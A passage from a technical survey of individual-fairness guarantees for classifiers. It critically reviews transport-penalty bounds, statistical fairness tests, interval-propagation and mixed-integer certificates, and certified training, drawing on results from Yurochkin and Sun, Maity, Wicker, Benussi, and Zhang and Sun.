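The same bound holds for counterparts somewhat further away than $\varepsilon$. Suppose a share $p$ of people have counterparts within a larger radius $r$ whose outputs differ from theirs by at least $\tau$. If $pr \le \varepsilon$, the adversary can move all of these people to their counterparts, so $p \le \delta/\tau$ as before. If $pr > \varepsilon$, it can move each of them with probability $\varepsilon/(pr)$, which changes the output by at least $\tau\varepsilon/r$ on average. When $r < \varepsilon\tau/\delta$,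 this change would exceed $\delta$, which is impossible, so only the first case can occur. The 20 per cent bound in the example therefore applies to counterparts less than five times the budget away.

The biased applicant score shows that this radius cannot be any larger. Its penalty is 0.1 at a budget of 0.05, so at most half of the applicants can have a counterpart closer than 0.1 whose score differs by 0.2. But every applicant has a counterpart with that score difference at a distance of exactly 0.1, which is far enough to change the name.

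Yurochkin and Sun square output distances in their experiments, so $\tau$ must be squared too. With a penalty of 0.02, 8 per cent of people could then have a typical logit difference of 0.5 or more.

### From a sample to the population

Let $\hat R(h)$ be the penalty computed on $n$ people instead of the whole population. Yurochkin and Sun prove that, with probability at least $1 - t$, every classifier in the class satisfies

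$$\big|\hat R(h) - R(h)\big| \le \frac{48\big(J + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} D_X D_Y\big)}{\sqrt n} + D_Y\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/t)}{2n}}.$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the largest possible distances between two inputs and between two outputs, and $J$ measures how rich the class of classifiers is. The right side shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so the measured penalty converges to the true one.

With realistic numbers, the theorem does not let a practitioner certify a trained model by inspecting $\hat R(h)$, although Yurochkin and Sun conclude that it does. If both diameters are 1 and the budget is 0.1, the term that contains $\varepsilon$ is $480/\sqrt n$. For 45,000 people, roughly the size of the Adult data, that is about 2.3, while the penalty itself cannot exceed 1. This term alone needs about 230,000 people to fall below 1 and 2.3 billion to reach 0.01, and $J$ adds to the bound. At the budget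 of 0.01 that Yurochkin and Sun used for incomes, the $\varepsilon$ term is ten times as large.

The bound is so loose partly because it has to cover every classifier that training might pick and every value of the dual variable $\lambda$ that might be optimal. The proof restricts $\lambda$ only by an upper limit of $D_Y/\varepsilon$, which Yurochkin and Sun call crude.

A developer who keeps some people out of the training data can do far better. Fix the classifier and a price first, then turn to the people held out. By weak duality, $\lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}[r_\lambda(h,X)]$ is an upper bound on the penalty at any price, and $r_\lambda$ always lies between 0 and $D_Y$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then gives with probability at least $1 - t$

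$$R(h) \le \lambda\varepsilon + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_\lambda(h, X_i) + D_Y\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/t)}{2n}}.$$

With 9,000 people and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is only 0.013. Computing $r_\lambda$ remains difficult because it requires finding each person's best counterpart.

### From the search to the true maximum

Gradient ascent may stop at or before a local maximum and miss a better counterpart. If the counterparts it finds stay within the budget on average, the output change they produce is a lower bound on the penalty for that sample. A low value can therefore mean either that the classifier is fair or that the search was poor. In the held-out inequality, an incomplete search makes the right side too small, so the guarantee no longer holds.

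*Statistical inference for individual fairness* deals with this by redefining the quantity under test. Maity, Xue and colleagues start at each person's input and follow the gradient of the prediction loss minus a multiple of the squared fair distance for a fixed time $T$. They define the endpoint as the person's counterpart, even if a worse one exists. They then divide the loss at the counterpart by the loss at the original input and average this ratio over people.

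Because the counterpart is now a definite function of the person, ordinary statistics apply. With average ratio $S_n$ and standard deviation $V_n$ over $n$ people, the test declares the classifier unfair if

$$S_n - 1.645\,\frac{V_n}{\sqrt n} > 1.25.$$

The threshold adapts the four-fifths rule of American employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the average ratio is 1.30 and the standard deviation is 1, the test rejects the classifier when run on 10,000 people but not when run on 1,000.

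On the Adult data, Maity and colleagues repeated the test ten times for each training method.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Average test statistic | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.817 | 3.68 | 10 |
| Sensitive directions removed | 0.825 | 1.66 | 9 |
| Group-fairness constraint | 0.800 | 5.71 | 10 |
| Worst-case loss (SenSR) | 0.765 | 1.02 | 0 |

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a classifier is fair, although failing it is good evidence that the classifier is unfair. The procedure keeps the chance of rejecting a fair classifier near 5 per cent for any search time, but it doesn't limit the chance of passing an unfair one. If the search stops early enough, unfair classifiers pass too, so Maity and colleagues set $T$ to 500 and advise running the search for as long as computing resources allow.

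The threshold is lenient too. In their simulation, a logistic regression passes with a coefficient of up to about 1.5 on the coordinate it should ignore. At 1.5, a one-unit change in that coordinate multiplies the odds by about 4.5. An auditor who wants positive evidence of fairness could instead require the upper confidence limit to lie below the threshold, perhaps a stricter one. Even that test would cover only the counterparts that this search reaches.

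### A constant score

A classifier that gives every input the same score has zero penalty, gets a perfect ratio of 1 in the statistical test, and would pass every certificate described below.

A classifier can have a low penalty because it gives nearly everyone the same answer. This probably happened when Zhang and Sun trained networks with one of Wicker and colleagues' certified methods and then changed the sensitive attribute of everyone in the test set. On the German Credit data, no decision changed, but accuracy was 70.5 per cent, about what a network would score by putting every applicant in the larger class, which holds about 70 per cent of them. On COMPAS, again no decision changed, and accuracy was 55.4 per cent, slightly below the 55.6 per cent of an untrained network.

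### Bounding the violation from above

A certificate has to err on the side of finding too much unfairness, so it needs an upper bound on the output change. Wicker and colleagues compute one for their own version of distributional individual fairness, which also lets the population shift. With $\gamma$ for the limit on that shift and $r$ for the radius of each comparison, their measure is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,P_X)\le\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\Big[\sup_{d_X(X,x')\le r} |h(X)-h(x')|\Big],$$

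where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. (They write $\delta$ for the radius and $\epsilon$ for the tolerance, the reverse of Yurochkin and Sun's usage.) A low value does not imply a low transport penalty. At a radius of 0.05, the measure misses the applicants' name bonus, however far the population shifts.

The computation first encloses all inputs within distance $r$ of a person in a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the squared fair distance is $v^\top S^{-1} v$ for a difference $v$, coordinate $i$ of the box runs from $x_i - r\sqrt{S_{ii}}$ to $x_i + r\sqrt{S_{ii}}$. The box also includes some inputs farther than $r$ from the person. For example, at a radius of 0.1, the applicants' metric allows either a change of name or a shift of 0.1 in qualification, but the box allows both together.

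Interval propagation then pushes the box through the network. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in intervals with centres $\mu$ and half-widths $w$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns these into

$$\text{centres } W\mu + b, \qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,w,$$

and the activation function, which never decreases, is applied to both ends of each interval. No input in the box can have an output outside the final interval, so the width of that interval bounds the output distance between any two inputs in the box. All this costs about as much as running the network twice. For a group A applicant with $q = 5$, the box gives scores from 0.245 to 0.455, a certified difference of 0.21. The true worst case is 0.20.

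In a real network the bound is much looser, because interval propagation doesn't track how units depend on each other. If two hidden units both equal $q$ and the output is their difference, the output is always zero. But when $q$ is between 5 and 6, interval propagation gives the output a range from −1 to 1.

For shifts in the population, Wicker and colleagues introduce a second budget. Each person $i$ gets an extra radius $\varphi_i$, and the extra radii may average at most $\gamma$. With $U_i$ for the certified width around person $i$, they maximise

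$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n U_i(r + \varphi_i).$$

If the shift moves a person by $\varphi_i$, the new position and every counterpart within $r$ of it lie within $r + \varphi_i$ of the old position. The width covers any such pair.

The result is an upper bound only if the solver finds the best possible division of the budget. Wicker and colleagues argue that it does, since each $U_i$ grows with the radius and this makes the problem quasi-convex. But growth alone doesn't guarantee that the solver finds the best division. If two people both have $U_i = \varphi_i^2$, giving one of them the whole budget is best, but a solver that starts from an equal split stays there. In the paper's comparison with a near-exhaustive search, the solver ended below the better value in 6 of 15 cases, by up to 0.033, when typical values were around 0.3. Wicker and colleagues consider errors of about 0.01 acceptable. That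 is reasonable for a measurement, but a proof fails if the bound is even slightly too low.

Weak duality would avoid the problem. If the budget limits the average of the $\varphi_i$, then for any price $\lambda$ the quantity

$$\lambda\gamma + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\varphi \ge 0}\big\{U_i(r+\varphi) - \lambda\varphi\big\}$$

is a valid upper bound, and each maximum involves a single number. Setting $r = 0$ and $\gamma = \varepsilon$ turns it into a bound on the transport penalty for the sample. The same maxima can replace $r_\lambda$ in the held-out inequality, which then covers the whole population without relying on gradient search. Such a certificate would be as loose as the intervals are.

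The way Wicker and colleagues define their metric is more worrying. They say they use the metric of Yurochkin and colleagues, which ignores the sensitive directions, and they set $S = I - P_A$. But in that metric $I - P_A$ takes the place of $S^{-1}$, and $I - P_A$ has no inverse. A coordinate that the metric ignores should be free to take any value, but the formula $r\sqrt{S_{ii}}$ gives it a width of zero. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the box is narrowest where it should be widest, and the certificates leave out the changes that matter most for fairness.

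### What the certified networks achieved

With that reservation, these are Wicker and colleagues' results for networks with two layers of 256 units on American census data. The radius was 0.05 and $\gamma$ was 0.1. Each bound is the certified average change in output over 1,000 people from the test set.

| Training | Income: accuracy | Income: bound | Employment: accuracy | Employment: bound | Coverage: accuracy | Coverage: bound |
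|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute removed | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.999 | 0.721 | 1.000 |
| Worst-case loss (SenSR) | 0.782 | 0.995 | 0.743 | 0.639 | 0.709 | 0.899 |
| Local bound | 0.771 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.178 | 0.699 | 0.288 |
| Distributional, upper bound | 0.725 | 0.042 | 0.724 | 0.067 | 0.681 | 0.071 |

A bound of 1 is uninformative because two scores can never differ by more than that. The SenSR network's bound of 0.995 on incomes is almost 1, so it does not show that the network is unfair. Interval bounds are often too loose to be useful for networks that were not trained to have tight ones, and the method in the last row minimises the bound that the table reports. Its networks do have a guarantee that the others lack, but they are between 4 and 9.5 points less accurate than networks trained without the sensitive attribute.

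The sample of 1,000 people also adds uncertainty. By Wicker and colleagues' formula, the error is up to 0.043 at 95 per cent confidence, as large as the best bound in the table.

They also trained networks on Californians and applied them to people in other states, setting $\gamma$ from the measured distances between the states' populations. A lower bound found by gradient search closely followed the largest certified violations in the shifted data, and the upper bound lay above them. But for a small network with two layers of 16 units, the gap between the two bounds grew to almost a factor of ten as $\gamma$ rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

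### Exact verification

In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) bound the largest output difference between any two points in the input space that are within a given fair distance of each other. The bound therefore doesn't rely on an average or a sample. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Two piecewise-linear curves enclose each activation function, one from above and one from below, and the 0–1 variables select the piece. With 32 grid points, the error for a sigmoid is about 0.00001. The solver tightens both a lower and an upper bound on the answer as it runs, so the upper bound is valid even if the solver is stopped early.

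The requirement is hard to meet. Benussi and colleagues trained networks without the sensitive attributes, and the bound already exceeded 0.5 for every network at a distance of 0.25. The pair of inputs that produces the bound may, however, describe two people who could never exist.

They also used the program instead of gradient ascent during training to find the worst counterpart of each example. On Adult, a network with 100 hidden units trained this way had a certified difference of at most 0.0007, compared with 0.042 for SenSR. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the bounds were on average nearly 28,000 times smaller than SenSR's.

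Numbers this small are somewhat suspicious. If a score can change by at most 0.0007 over a distance of 0.2, then the scores of two people who are 2 apart and differ only in continuous features, such as age, can differ by at most 0.007. Either the network decides mostly by categories such as occupation, or its decisions depend on differences in the third decimal place. Balanced accuracy did not drop, because it depends only on which side of the cut-off each score is on. But in the second case, a cut-off would still separate people with almost identical scores, and the certificate would not rule this out.

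The main obstacle is time. Training a network with two layers of 16 units on credit card data took 710 minutes, compared with 9 seconds for SenSR. Wicker and colleagues, citing this work, say that 32 hidden units can take up to 12 hours. They trained networks of 4,096 units in under an hour on a laptop with their own methods. Verifying a finished network takes much less computation than training one this way, since training solves an optimization problem for every example in every batch. Benussi and colleagues got informative bounds within three minutes for networks with thousands of units, although the bounds loosened as the networks grew.

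### Guarantees for a narrower rule

Certified training is easier under Zhang and Sun's narrower rule, which covers only changes to the sensitive attribute itself. They start with a network that has tiny random weights. On the census income data, proving this initial network fair took 38 minutes, and its accuracy was 75.4 per cent, about the same as predicting a low income for everybody. During training, they replace each person's sensitive attribute with a random value at a rate chosen so that the attribute's influence on the updates cancels out.

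The network trained with this method was 83.2 per cent accurate, against 83.3 per cent with ordinary training, and changing the sensitive attribute changed none of its decisions on the test set. Training took only 2 per cent longer. On data about law students, the method lost almost no accuracy and all decisions stayed the same when the sensitive attribute changed, compared with 25.6 per cent under ordinary training.

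Zhang and Sun call the result a formal guarantee for all inputs, but their theorem states only that the network is *expected* to remain fair after an update. The argument also relies on a linear approximation for small steps. Actual updates are computed from finite batches, so they vary around their expected value. The paper bounds the probability of a large deviation in one step, but small deviations could add up over thousands of steps.

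Verifying the network again after training would show whether it is fair, but this is hard. On an existing income classifier, the verifier took almost three hours to process 21 of 16,000 regions of the input space. It found violations in 15 and could not decide the other 6.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses existing networks that turn out to be unfair. Most earlier repair methods find the neurons or weights at fault and adjust them by rules of thumb, while this paper aims for guarantees that hold with certainty. It uses the same narrow description of individual fairness as Zhang and Sun.
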